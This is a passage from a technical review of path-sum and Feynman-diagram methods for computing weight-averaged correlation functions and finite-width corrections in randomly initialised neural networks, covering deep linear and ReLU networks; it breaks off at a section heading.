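# Sum-over-paths and Feynman-diagram expansions for correlation functions in randomly initialised neural networks

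## Random networks, averages over weights and the expansion in one over the width

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, called neurons, which pass numbers forward through adjustable coefficients called weights. Training usually starts from random weights, so an untrained network is a random function whose output for a given input changes with each draw of the weights. Sum-over-paths and Feynman-diagram expansions are two methods for averaging outputs, gradients or products of the two over all draws. Both methods write the average as a sum of many terms, grouped by powers of 1/n, where n is the width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer. The leading term describes an infinitely wide network, which theorists can solve almost completely, and the later terms correct for finite width.

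### The network and its random start

Most of this literature deals with the fully connected network, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron of the layer before. The input x is a list of $n_0$ numbers, and L hidden layers of n neurons follow. The rule is

$$z^{(1)}_i = b^{(1)}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n_0} W^{(1)}_{ij}x_j,\qquad z^{(\ell+1)}_i = b^{(\ell+1)}_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n}W^{(\ell+1)}_{ij}\,\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j\big).$$

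Here $z^{(\ell)}_i$ is the preactivation of neuron i in layer ℓ, the W's are the weights and the b's are constants called biases. Each neuron applies the activation function σ to its preactivation. Common choices are tanh and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is $f(x)=z^{(L+1)}(x)$, which we take to be a single number for simplicity. If $\sigma(z)=z$, the network is a deep linear network, the easiest case to compute.

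At the start of training, each weight is an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $C_W/n$ (or $C_W/n_0$ in the first layer), and each bias is Gaussian with variance $C_b$. Dividing by $n$ keeps the size of the sum over $n$ neurons independent of the width.

One reason to study averages over these draws is that small errors in the weight variance compound with depth. A ReLU discards half of a symmetric signal, so without biases the mean square of the preactivations changes by a factor of $C_W/2$ per layer. Over 30 layers, $C_W=1$ shrinks it about a billionfold, and $C_W=3$ inflates it by a factor of about 190,000. The mean square of the gradients changes by the same factor per layer, since they propagate back through the same matrices. Without knowing this beforehand, one would have to search over width, depth, activation function, variances and learning rate by trial.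 In *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) give the cost of that search as a main motive for the theory, since the statistics of random networks show in which combinations these settings matter. Another reason is that the initialisation of a very wide network determines how its training goes.

### Correlation functions and the neural tangent kernel

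The ensemble average, written $\mathbb{E}$, is the average over all draws of the weights and biases with the inputs held fixed. A correlation function is the ensemble average of a product of outputs, preactivations or their derivatives at chosen inputs. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) focus on such averages in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, and three of their examples recur throughout the subject.

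The simplest is $\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)f(x_2)]$, the covariance of the outputs at two inputs. With $x_1=x_2$ it measures how large the output typically is. (The average of a single output is zero, because reversing the sign of every last-layer weight and bias reverses f and leaves the distribution as it was.)

The next involves gradients. Let θ be the list of all parameters, and write $g_\mu(x)$ for the derivative of f(x) with respect to the parameter $\theta_\mu$. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is

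$$\Theta(x_1,x_2)=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x_1)\,g_\mu(x_2),$$

and its ensemble average is a correlation function. Its importance comes from training. Suppose gradient descent with very small steps (gradient flow) reduces the squared error on examples $(x_j,y_j)$. The chain rule then yields, as Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, set out,

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\sum_j \Theta(x,x_j)\,\big(y_j-f(x_j)\big).$$

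Each training example moves the output at $x$ by the network's current error on that example times the kernel between the two points. If $\Theta(x,x_j)$ is zero, training on example $j$ does not change the output at $x$.

The size of Θ depends on the choice of parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, Golikov and colleagues find that the initial kernel grows in proportion to n if the parameters are the raw weights. The usual remedy is to write $W=\sqrt{C_W/n}\,\hat W$, where $\hat W$ has variance one, and to train $\hat W$, with the biases rescaled likewise. This does not change the distribution of the network function at initialisation, but it keeps the gradients at a sensible size at every width. Θ below is the kernel for these rescaled parameters.

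The remaining example appears when one asks how fast the kernel itself moves. Differentiating Θ along gradient flow produces second derivatives of f, multiplied by two first derivatives and by an error $f(x')-y'$. The part with the target $y'$ contains three factors of f and averages to zero by the sign reversal above. With $h_{\mu\nu}(x)$ for the second derivative of f(x) with respect to $\theta_\mu$ and $\theta_\nu$, the rest is made of averages of the form

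$$\sum_{\mu,\nu}\mathbb{E}\big[g_\mu(x_1)\,g_\nu(x_2)\,h_{\mu\nu}(x_3)\,f(x_4)\big].$$

If this is small, the kernel barely moves at first and the equation for f is close to linear.

### Wick's theorem and connected correlation functions

The tool for such averages is Wick's theorem, which probabilists know as Isserlis' theorem. The average of a product of centred Gaussian variables equals the sum, over all ways of grouping them into pairs, of the products of the pairs' covariances. With four variables and covariances $K_{ab}=\mathbb{E}[z_az_b]$ there are three pairings:

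$$\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2z_3z_4]=K_{12}K_{34}+K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23}.$$

Six jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero have 15 pairings and eight have 105, while a product of an odd number of them averages to zero. Suppose two such variables u and v each have variance 1, and their covariance is 1/2. In $\mathbb{E}[u^2v^2]$, pairing u with u and v with v contributes 1, and each of the two cross pairings contributes 1/4, so the total is 1.5. If u and v were independent, it would be 1. If all four variables are the same variable with variance K, each of the three pairings contributes $K^2$, so the fourth moment is $3K^2$.

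That last fact supplies a test for Gaussian behaviour. For any centred variable z, form

$$\mathbb{E}[z^4]-3\,\big(\mathbb{E}[z^2]\big)^2 .$$

This is zero if z is Gaussian, and it is the simplest connected correlation function beyond the variance. In general, a connected correlation function, which statisticians call a joint cumulant, is a correlation function minus every product of lower-order connected ones. For four different centred variables, this means subtracting the three products in Wick's formula. Beyond second order, connected correlation functions vanish for Gaussian variables, so nonzero values measure how far the variables are from Gaussian.

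In a neural network the departure has a definite cause. Hold the preactivations of layer ℓ fixed. Each preactivation in layer ℓ+1 is then a sum of independent Gaussian weights times fixed numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian, with variance

$$S=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j\big)^2 .$$

All neurons of layer ℓ+1 share this S, which varies from draw to draw. For fixed S, the fourth moment of each preactivation is $3S^2$. After averaging over S, the connected fourth moment is $3\,(\mathbb{E}[S^2]-\mathbb{E}[S]^2)$, three times the variance of S. The covariance between the squares of two different neurons in the layer is the variance of S. Bahri and colleagues divide the four-point function (the connected correlation function of four preactivations) by three so that the two agree. The variance of S therefore accounts for both a neuron's non-Gaussian behaviour and its correlation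 with other neurons in the layer.

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, no biases and $C_W=2$, the hidden preactivations are exactly independent and Gaussian, with some variance $K$. The mean of $\sigma(z)^2$ is $K/2$ and the mean of $\sigma(z)^4$ is $\tfrac32K^2$, so $\sigma(z)^2$ has variance $\tfrac32K^2-\tfrac14K^2=\tfrac54K^2$. Averaging $n$ such terms and multiplying by $C_W=2$ gives $S$, which has mean $K$ and variance $5K^2/n$. The fourth moment of the output is therefore $3\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]=3K^2(1+5/n)$. At width 100 this is $3.15K^2$, compared with $3K^2$ for a Gaussian of the same variance. Deeper networks need a recursion for the four-point function from layer to layer.

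### The infinite-width limit

As n grows, S becomes an average over more and more neurons and settles on its mean. The shared source of variation disappears, and the neurons of each layer become independent and Gaussian. All that remains to compute is their covariance at pairs of inputs, the kernel $K^{(\ell)}(x,x')$, which obeys a recursion:

$$K^{(1)}(x,x')=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n_0}\,x\cdot x',\qquad K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,\big\langle\sigma(z)\sigma(z')\big\rangle_{K^{(\ell)}} .$$

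The angle brackets stand for an average over two centred Gaussian variables z and z′ whose variances and covariance are the entries of $K^{(\ell)}$ at x and x′. For ReLU the average has a closed form. Without biases, if the preactivations at two inputs have correlation cos φ in one layer, their correlation in the next layer is $[\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi]/\pi$, so preactivations at different inputs become more correlated with depth. For two perpendicular inputs, the correlation is 0 in the first layer, $1/\pi\approx0.32$ in the second and about 0.49 in the third.

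The limit holds whether the widths go to infinity one layer after another or all together, and Bahri and colleagues note that it extends to convolutional and attention layers if the weights are scaled correctly. A Gaussian process is a function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and this kernel is often called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

The NTK simplifies as well. At infinite width it is the same for every draw, and it obeys a recursion of its own, which starts from $\Theta^{(1)}=K^{(1)}$:

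$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')+C_W\,\big\langle\sigma'(z)\sigma'(z')\big\rangle_{K^{(\ell)}}\,\Theta^{(\ell)}(x,x').$$

The first term comes from the parameters of layer ℓ+1, and the second from all earlier parameters, whose influence passes through the derivative σ′.

More surprisingly, the kernel does not change during training. Golikov and colleagues show why with one hidden layer, $f(x)=n^{-1/2}\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_ix)$. The factor $n^{-1/2}$ appears in every gradient, so each weight, itself of order one, moves by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. The kernel is an average over n neurons, none of which has moved appreciably, so it stays where it was. The output still moves by an order-one amount, because n small changes, each with an effect of order 1/n, all push the same way. Jacot and colleagues proved the general statement in 2018 for smooth activation functions, with the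 widths going to infinity in sequence. With Θ constant, the training equation has an explicit solution on the training set,

$$f_t=y+e^{-\Theta t}(f_0-y),$$

where f and y are lists of outputs and targets and Θ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Everything on the right is known at the start. This is the precise sense in which initialisation determines the training of a very wide network.

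The frozen-kernel approximation and the corrections computed around it apply only at small learning rates. Bahri and colleagues describe networks trained with a learning rate somewhat above a critical value. In these networks the error first rises, the kernel then changes by an order-one amount however wide the network is, and training still converges.

### Criticality

At a single input the ReLU recursion is $K^{(\ell+1)}=C_b+\tfrac{C_W}{2}K^{(\ell)}$. Each layer multiplies a small change in the previous layer's kernel by $C_W/2$, which is called the susceptibility. Criticality is the choice of variances at which the kernel neither grows nor shrinks exponentially with depth, which requires a susceptibility of one. For ReLU that means $C_W=2$, with $C_b=0$ so that the biases do not add to the kernel at each layer. The kernel at a single input is then $2|x|^2/n_0$ in every layer.

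For other activation functions, the multiplier $\tfrac{C_W}{2}\langle(\sigma^2)''\rangle$ controls the size of the signal, and $C_W\langle(\sigma')^2\rangle$ controls the difference between two nearby inputs. Criticality requires both to equal one at the value where the kernel settles. For ReLU they coincide. For tanh the critical values are $C_b=0$ and $C_W=1$, where the kernel still decays, but only like $1/(2\ell)$. Away from criticality, a tanh network makes either all inputs converge exponentially fast or neighbouring inputs diverge. In experiments cited by Bahri and colleagues, the greatest depth at which training works increased as the variances approached the critical line.

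Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, checked the value $C_W=2$ for ReLU on sampled networks of width 200 and up to 30 layers, averaging the NTK over 1,000 initialisations. The mean kernel grew linearly with depth at $C_W=2$, grew exponentially above it and decayed exponentially below it. The infinite-width recursion predicts this linear growth at a single input, where each layer adds the same constant K.

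### What infinite width leaves out

The solvable limit leaves out several effects that occur in real networks. In the limit, neurons in a layer are independent, but at finite width they share a fluctuating variance. Every draw of the weights gives the same kernel, so the theory does not capture how much two random initialisations of the same architecture differ. Because the kernel also stays fixed during training, the hidden layers learn nothing, and the network fits the data with the random features it had at initialisation. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, use the common name for this, the "lazy" regime, and list finite-width effects among the main frontiers of the theory.

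One way back towards real networks is to keep the limit as a first approximation and write an average A at width n as

$$A=A_0+\frac{A_1}{n}+\frac{A_2}{n^2}+\dots$$

Here $A_0$ is the infinite-width value. The one-hidden-layer example above is a series of this form that stops after the 1/n term. The expansion is in powers of 1/n because layers act on one another through averages over n neurons, whose variance falls like 1/n. Three quantities that vanish at infinite width are of order 1/n at finite width: the covariance between squared preactivations, the variance of the NTK over draws, and the NTK's mean rate of change at the start of training, which reflects feature learning. $A_1$ therefore gives the leading contribution to each. Simulation could estimate these averages for any one network, but a formula for $A_1$ also shows how they depend on depth, activation function and variances.

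The expansion in 1/n needs a small depth-to-width ratio L/n, so a width of 100 may be ample for a shallow network but too small for a deep one. Bahri and colleagues argue this from deep linear networks with $C_W=1$ and equal widths, where L+1 random matrices multiply the length of the input by L+1 independent factors, each close to one. The logarithm of each factor has a variance of about 1/(2n). (Their lecture notes give 1/(4n), but the logarithm of a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom has variance about 2/n, and taking the square root to get a length divides that by four.) These variances add up to about L/(2n). With 50 matrices of width 100, the total is 0.25, and a typical draw stretches or shrinks the input by a factor of about 1.6. With 5 matrices of width 1,000, the typical deviation is 5 per cent.

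### Two ways to organise the sum

In a deep linear network without biases, the output is a sum over paths. Each path picks one neuron in every layer from input to output and contributes its input coordinate times the product of the weights along it. With $n_0$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, there are $n_0n^L$ paths. The same formula holds in a ReLU network, except that a path counts only if all its neurons are active. A product of several outputs is a sum over several paths at once. Averaging over the weights removes every term in which some weight appears an odd number of times, because positive and negative draws cancel, so the surviving paths run in pairs. Two independent pairs pass through the same neuron of a given layer with probability $1/n$, which is called a collision. Corrections to the infinite-width result come from collisions, and they involve $L/n$ because collisions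 can happen in any of $L$ layers.

The sum over pairings applies Wick's theorem to the weights themselves. Two weights of the same layer have covariance $C_W/n$ if they are the same weight and zero otherwise, so a pairing contributes only when their neuron indices agree. The corresponding Feynman diagram has a vertex for each factor of f and an edge for each pair of weights. Each neuron index that remains free contributes a factor of n, and the variances contribute factors of 1/n, so counting these factors gives the power of n without evaluating the diagram. Dyer and Gur-Ari found that connected graphs shrink faster with width than disconnected ones, and connected correlation functions keep only the connected graphs. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) uses related diagrams to expand in training time around the start of training. With a general activation function the output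 is not a polynomial in the weights, so Guillen and colleagues use diagrams that go from one layer to the next. This method of counting powers comes from particle physics. In *A Planar Diagram Theory for Strong Interactions* (1974), 't Hooft drew the two indices of an N-by-N matrix field as a double line, got a factor of N from each closed index line, and so ordered the diagrams by powers of 1/N.

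## Deep linear networks: counting pairings of weights

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L+1 random matrices in turn. It can represent only linear functions, and sometimes fewer of them than a single matrix can. The extreme example in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) is a hidden layer with one neuron, which reduces the whole input to a single number. Theorists study deep linear networks because every average over their weights has an exact formula that already contains the depth-to-width ratio that matters for nonlinear networks.

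The network in this section has one output, no biases and $C_W=1$, the critical value for a linear network. Its weights therefore have variance $1/n$, except in the first layer, where the variance is $1/n_0$. (Another $C_W$ would multiply the output by the constant $C_W^{(L+1)/2}$ and leave the shape of its distribution alone.)

### The average square

Writing out the matrix products gives

$$f(x)=\sum_{j_0=1}^{n_0}\sum_{j_1=1}^{n}\cdots\sum_{j_L=1}^{n}W^{(L+1)}_{j_L}\,W^{(L)}_{j_Lj_{L-1}}\cdots W^{(1)}_{j_1j_0}\,x_{j_0}.$$

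Each choice of $j_0,\dots,j_L$ is one path. The square of f is a double sum, over a path j and a second path k. Weights in different layers are independent, so the average of each term splits into one factor per layer. In the last layer the factor $\mathbb{E}[W_{j_L}W_{k_L}]$ is $1/n$ if $j_L=k_L$ and zero otherwise, so the two paths must use the same neuron in the last hidden layer. The next matrix down gives zero unless $j_{L-1}=k_{L-1}$ as well, and so on to the input. Only identical paths survive. Each of them contributes $x_{j_0}^2/(n_0n^L)$, and $n^L$ paths start from each input coordinate, so

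$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]=\frac{|x|^2}{n_0}=K .$$

The width has cancelled. With two different inputs the same steps give $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'/n_0$.

The cancellation can be seen in a network with a single input $x=1$ and two hidden neurons, whose output is $f=v_1u_1+v_2u_2$. The first-layer weights $u_1,u_2$ have variance 1 and the output weights $v_1,v_2$ have variance 1/2. In $f^2$, the squares $v_1^2u_1^2$ and $v_2^2u_2^2$ average 1/2 each, and the cross term $2v_1u_1v_2u_2$ averages to zero because each weight appears in it only once, so the average of $f^2$ is 1.

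### The fourth moment: nine pairings, then 27

The fourth power of f is a sum over four paths. Each weight matrix contributes four factors, and Wick's theorem gives three ways to pair them: (12)(34), (13)(24) or (14)(23), where the numbers label the paths. The pairing can differ from one matrix to the next.

With one hidden layer there are two weight matrices and so 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. Let $i_1,\dots,i_4$ be the hidden neurons on the four paths, and suppose the output weights pair as (12)(34). This forces $i_1=i_2$ and $i_3=i_4$. If the first-layer weights also pair as (12)(34), they add no new condition, and two neuron indices remain free. That makes $n^2$ terms, each with two output-weight covariances of $1/n$, for a total of 1. If the first-layer weights pair as (13)(24) instead, then $i_1=i_3$ too and all four paths go through one neuron. Only n terms remain, and the total is $1/n$.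 The first-layer covariances and the input supply a factor $K^2$ in every case. Three combinations have matching pairings and six do not, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f^4]=K^2\Big(3+\frac6n\Big)=3K^2\Big(1+\frac2n\Big).$$

For the two-neuron example the formula gives 6. Direct multiplication agrees: $v_1^4u_1^4$ and $v_2^4u_2^4$ average 9/4 each, and $6v_1^2u_1^2v_2^2u_2^2$ averages 6/4.

In the example, the term in which all four paths use neuron 1 is a single term in the path sum, but all nine pairings contribute to it, each adding 1/4 to its average of 9/4. Counting by paths therefore divides the same total differently than counting by pairings. Two pairs of paths pass through the same hidden neuron with probability $1/n$, which triples the value of the term, so the total is $3[(1-1/n)+3/n]=3(1+2/n)$. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*,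 use this sort of path counting for a much larger class of random matrices.

With two hidden layers there are three weight matrices and 27 combinations of pairings. A hidden layer has two free neuron indices if the matrices on either side of it have the same pairing, and one if their pairings differ.

| Pairings of the three matrices | Combinations | Free neuron indices | Each contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
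| All the same | 3 | 4 | $1$ |
| Change at one hidden layer | 12 | 3 | $1/n$ |
| Change at both hidden layers | 12 | 2 | $1/n^2$ |

The sum is $3+12/n+12/n^2=3(1+2/n)^2$, again times $K^2$.

The general formula follows from moving up through the network one layer at a time. The first matrix has three pairings to choose from. At each hidden layer the next matrix can keep the current pairing, in one way and with factor 1, or change it, in two ways and with factor $1/n$. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the result by $1+2/n$:

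$$\mathbb{E}[f^4]=3K^2\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{L}.$$

If the widths differ, the power becomes a product of $1+2/n_\ell$ over the hidden layers. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* and the lecture notes of Bahri and colleagues derive the same result as a recursion for the four-point function. The book counts weight matrices as layers, so its exponent is one less than its L. When $n=1$, the output is the product of the input and L+1 independent Gaussian weights. Each weight has a fourth moment of three times its squared variance, so the output's fourth moment is $3^{L+1}K^2$, which matches the formula.

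Nothing in the argument needs the four inputs to be equal. The pairing of the first matrix decides which inputs appear together, and the choices above it always add up to $(1+2/n)^L$. With $K_{ab}$ for the kernel at inputs a and b,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)f(x_2)f(x_3)f(x_4)]=\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{L}\big(K_{12}K_{34}+K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23}\big).$$

The bracket is Wick's formula for Gaussian outputs, so finite width only multiplies it by a constant.

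### What the formula gives at width 100

For $n=100$ and $L=10$, the factor is $1.02^{10}\approx1.22$, so the fourth moment is about $3.66K^2$, against $3K^2$ for a Gaussian variable with the same variance. The fourth moment is a sum over $3^{11}=177{,}147$ combinations of pairings, but few contribute much. The three in which the pairing never changes contribute $3K^2$, the 60 in which it changes once contribute $0.6K^2$, and the 540 in which it changes twice contribute $0.054K^2$. The rest together contribute about $0.003K^2$.

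The excess also gives the variance of S, the shared quantity that makes neurons in a layer depend on one another. This variance is $[(1+2/n)^L-1]K^2$, which here is $0.22K^2$. If the network had several outputs, the squares of any two would have a correlation of about 0.08.

At depth 100 the expansion stops being useful for this width. The exact factor is $1.02^{100}\approx7.24$, while the series cut off after its first correction gives $1+2L/n=3$. This happens because a pairing can change at any hidden layer, so there are $6L$ combinations with one change, each contributing $1/n$.

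### A check without pairings

The same moment follows from an argument that never pairs weights. Let $q_\ell$ be the mean square of the preactivations in layer ℓ, $q_\ell=\frac1n\sum_j (z^{(\ell)}_j)^2$. Hold layer ℓ fixed. The preactivations of layer ℓ+1 are then n independent Gaussian variables with variance $q_\ell$. The sum of the squares of n independent standard Gaussians is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom, $\chi^2_n$, so the ratio $q_{\ell+1}/q_\ell$ is distributed as $\chi^2_n/n$. This distribution does not depend on what happened in earlier layers, and therefore the ratios are independent. The output is a Gaussian variable with variance $q_L$, and so

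$$f^2\;\overset{d}{=}\;K\,g^2\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\chi^2_{n,\ell}}{n},$$

where the sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, g is a standard Gaussian and all the variables on the right are independent. Hanin and Nica state this product for the squared length of the output vector, and a short proof appears in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019).

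A chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom has mean n, and its square has mean $n^2+2n$. In the mean of the squared product, each hidden layer therefore contributes a factor $(n^2+2n)/n^2=1+2/n$ and $g^4$ contributes a factor 3, which reproduces $3K^2(1+2/n)^L$.

The product gives all the other moments just as easily:

$$\mathbb{E}[f^{2m}]=(2m-1)!!\;K^m\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)\Big(1+\frac4n\Big)\cdots\Big(1+\frac{2m-2}{n}\Big)\Big]^{L}.$$

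Here $(2m-1)!!=1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2m-1)$ is the number of pairings of $2m$ objects. For the sixth moment the bracket is $1+6/n+8/n^2$. The coefficients come from counting pairings. Six objects have 15 pairings, and when each is combined with the same fixed pairing, 1 leaves three neuron indices free, 6 leave two and 8 leave one.

Higher moments are further from their Gaussian values. At $n=100$ and $L=10$, the sixth moment is 1.80 times its Gaussian value and the eighth is 3.23 times. The leading relative correction to the moment of order $2m$ is $m(m-1)L/n$, because any two of the $m$ pairs of paths can collide. A width large enough to bring the variance and fourth moment close to their Gaussian values may therefore be far too small to do the same for the tails of the distribution.

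The full density of the output is also known. A chi-squared variable is a special case of a Gamma variable, and products of Gamma variables have densities given by Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions expressible as contour integrals. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives the output density for linear networks by induction over the layers and obtains the moments from it. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) treats the same functions as densities of products of Gamma variables and derives expansions of them for large networks.

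### Drawing the pairings

For longer products of outputs, lists of pairings soon become unmanageable. The diagrams of Dyer and Gur-Ari, with a vertex for each output and an edge for each pair of weights, keep only the information that determines the power of n. An output contains one weight from each of the L+1 matrices, so each vertex has L+1 edges, one for each matrix. One diagram therefore stands for one complete choice of pairings. (If the average also contains derivatives, matching derivatives force some of the edges to be present.)

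$\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ has one diagram, with two vertices joined by L+1 edges. With one hidden layer, $\mathbb{E}[f^4]$ has nine diagrams. Three consist of two separate pairs of vertices, each pair joined by two edges. The other six are squares whose sides alternate between the first and second weight matrices.

Each vertex contributes a factor $n^{-L/2}$. All but the first of its $L+1$ weights have variance $1/n$. Each edge pairs two weights and contributes one factor of their variance, so each of these $L$ weights accounts for $n^{-1/2}$.

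Each free neuron index contributes a factor of $n$. With one hidden layer, the edges form closed loops and all vertices on a loop share one hidden neuron, so each loop contributes one factor of $n$. Two separate pairs have two loops and four vertices, which gives $n^2\cdot n^{-2}=1$. A square has one loop and four vertices, which gives $n\cdot n^{-2}=1/n$.

With more hidden layers a single line per edge is not enough. The covariance of a matrix between two hidden layers is

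$$\mathbb{E}[W_{ij}W_{kl}]=\frac1n\,\delta_{ik}\,\delta_{jl},$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i=k$ and 0 otherwise. It contains two constraints, one for the neurons above the matrix and one for the neurons below. Dyer and Gur-Ari therefore follow 't Hooft and draw the edge as a double line, with one line for each constraint. Edges of the first and last matrices remain single, because one end of each lies at the input or the output, where there is no sum over n neurons. Each vertex splits into L points, one per hidden layer, and two lines meet at every point: one from the matrix below that layer and one from the matrix above. The lines must then close up into loops, and each loop lies in one hidden layer and carries one free neuron index.

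A diagram with m vertices and l loops is therefore of order $n^{\,l-mL/2}$. For four outputs and two hidden layers, $mL/2=4$. The 27 diagrams have 4, 3 or 2 loops, matching the number of free indices in the table above, so they are of order $1$, $1/n$ and $1/n^2$ respectively. Loop counting also applies beyond linear networks. In the field theory of *Deep neural networks as lattice gauge theories* (2026), each loop also contributes a factor of the width from the sum over neuron indices.

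One can instead draw the same count with indices as nodes and weights as edges, the form used for the diagrams in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*. Pairing two weights glues their edges together and merges the nodes at their ends, and the number of nodes that remain after all the pairings gives the power of the size. For the linear network, this means gluing four paths together according to the pairings.

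### Diagrams as surfaces

Counting the loops in a large diagram is still laborious, but geometry gives a bound on their number. *On the refined counting of graphs on surfaces* (2012) describes the construction for matrix fields in physics. Each line borders a thin strip on one side and a disc on the other, so a diagram is a surface made of discs joined along strips. The number of discs is the power of N, the matrix size. Shrinking the strips to lines leaves an ordinary graph drawn on the surface, with the discs as its faces. Physicists call this a triangulation of the surface, although the faces can have any number of sides.

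The standard first example, which appears in *Les Houches lectures on matrix models and topological strings*, has two vertices joined by three double edges. If the edges connect without a twist, they form three loops, so the diagram contributes $N^3$ and fits on a sphere. If the edges cross, they form only one loop, so the diagram contributes $N$ and needs a torus.

In a linear network with two hidden layers, the diagram for $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ also has two vertices and three edges, but it has two faces rather than three. The edges of the first and last matrices are single lines, so they have a face on only one side. The outer face is therefore missing, and the surface is a disc whose rim consists of those two edges. Dyer and Gur-Ari contrast this with a model in which the input and output weights are also n-by-n matrices and the output is the trace of the product. Every edge is then double,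 so no face is missing and the surfaces are closed.

Each of the 27 diagrams of the fourth moment corresponds to a surface. The three of order 1 are pairs of separate discs, and the 12 of order $1/n$ are single discs with four vertices on the boundary. The other 12 are of order $1/n^2$. In six of them, the first and last matrices have the same pairing and the middle one differs, so the boundary consists of two circles and the surface is a ring. In the remaining six, all three pairings differ, the boundary is a single circle, and the surface is a Möbius strip. Rings and Möbius strips give the same power of $n$ because that power depends only on the Euler characteristic, which is the same for both.

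### Why connected diagrams are small

The Euler characteristic of a surface is $\chi=v-e+l$, where v, e and l are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a graph that divides the surface into discs. Every such graph gives the same χ. The sphere has $\chi=2$, the largest value for any connected surface, and each hole cut into a surface lowers χ by one. A connected surface with a boundary therefore has $\chi\le1$, with equality for the disc.

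Now take one connected piece of a diagram, with v vertices. Each vertex has L+1 edges and each edge has two ends, so $e=(L+1)v/2$. By the rules above the piece is of order $n^s$ with $s=l-Lv/2$. Substituting both into the Euler characteristic gives

$$\chi=v-\frac{(L+1)v}{2}+l=\frac v2+s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\chi-\frac v2\le1-\frac v2 .$$

The bound applies because every vertex has an edge from the first matrix, and that edge lies on the boundary. Combining the bounds for each connected piece shows that a diagram with $m$ vertices and $c$ such pieces is at most of order $n^{c-m/2}$ at any depth.

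Each weight matrix pairs up all the vertices, so every connected piece has an even number of them, and a diagram with m vertices has at most m/2 pieces. Only diagrams that split into separate pairs reach order 1, and these are the Gaussian terms of Wick's formula. Connected correlation functions contain only connected diagrams, which are at most of order $n^{1-m/2}$. The connected function of four outputs is therefore of order $1/n$, that of six is of order $1/n^2$, and each further pair of outputs contributes another factor of $1/n$.

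The exact moments confirm the result for six outputs. At one input the connected six-point function is $15K^3$ times

$$\Big(1+\frac6n+\frac8{n^2}\Big)^{L}-3\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{L}+2 .$$

The constants cancel, as do the $1/n$ terms, $6L/n$ and $-6L/n$, so the first surviving term is $(12L^2-4L)/n^2$. The geometric argument gives the power of $n$ at a given depth but not the coefficient. This coefficient grows like $L^2$, so the size of the correlation function in a deep network depends on $(L/n)^2$, not on $1/n^2$ alone.

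### Why the linear case is exact

The output of a linear network is a polynomial of degree $L+1$ in the weights. Products of outputs and their derivatives with respect to the weights are also polynomials. Wick's theorem averages each term of a polynomial exactly, using a finite number of pairings. The series in $1/n$ for a given moment therefore has finitely many terms, and it is exact unless truncated. For example, $(1+2/n)^L$ has no term beyond $n^{-L}$.

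The same treatment works for other models whose loss is a polynomial in the weights. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* applies it to a tensor factorisation model trained by gradient flow. All time derivatives of the loss at the start of training are also polynomials in the weights, so Wick's theorem gives their averages exactly. These averages determine the coefficients of the averaged loss's power series in time. Each coefficient is exact, but the series may not converge.

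With an activation function, the argument fails at its first step. In a ReLU network, which paths contribute depends on the weights being averaged over. At a single input the calculation still works, but the 2 in $1+2/n$ becomes 5. For polynomial activation functions, Muça Cirone, Hamdan and Salvi (2024), in *Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks*, make Wick's theorem usable again by expanding the network into a sum of tree-shaped products of matrices. With tanh, an exact count of pairings is no longer available.

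## ReLU networks at one input: counting paths that meet

A ReLU neuron either passes its preactivation on unchanged or outputs zero. Let $\xi^{(\ell)}_j$ be 1 if neuron j of layer ℓ is on, meaning that its preactivation is positive, and 0 if it is off. Then $\sigma(z)=\xi z$, and a ReLU network without biases computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j_0,\dots,j_L}x_{j_0}\,W^{(1)}_{j_1j_0}\,\xi^{(1)}_{j_1}\,W^{(2)}_{j_2j_1}\,\xi^{(2)}_{j_2}\cdots\xi^{(L)}_{j_L}\,W^{(L+1)}_{j_L}.$$

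This is the path sum of a deep linear network with one extra factor for each hidden layer. A path contributes only if all its neurons are on. For example, suppose a network has one input and two hidden neurons, with incoming weights 0.8 and −0.5 and outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$. At x = 1 only the first neuron is on, and the output is $0.8v_1$. At x = −1 only the second is on, and the output is $0.5v_2$.

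A small change in x leaves every neuron's state unchanged, unless some preactivation is exactly zero. The derivative of f with respect to the input coordinate $x_p$ is therefore the sum over the paths that start at p, without the factor $x_p$. Path sums of this kind matter for training because the derivative of f with respect to a weight is the activation just below that weight times the sum over the paths from the neuron just above it to the output.

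The states ξ depend on the weights, so Wick's theorem does not apply directly to this sum. At a single nonzero input, this problem can be avoided.

### Replacing the on/off pattern with coin flips

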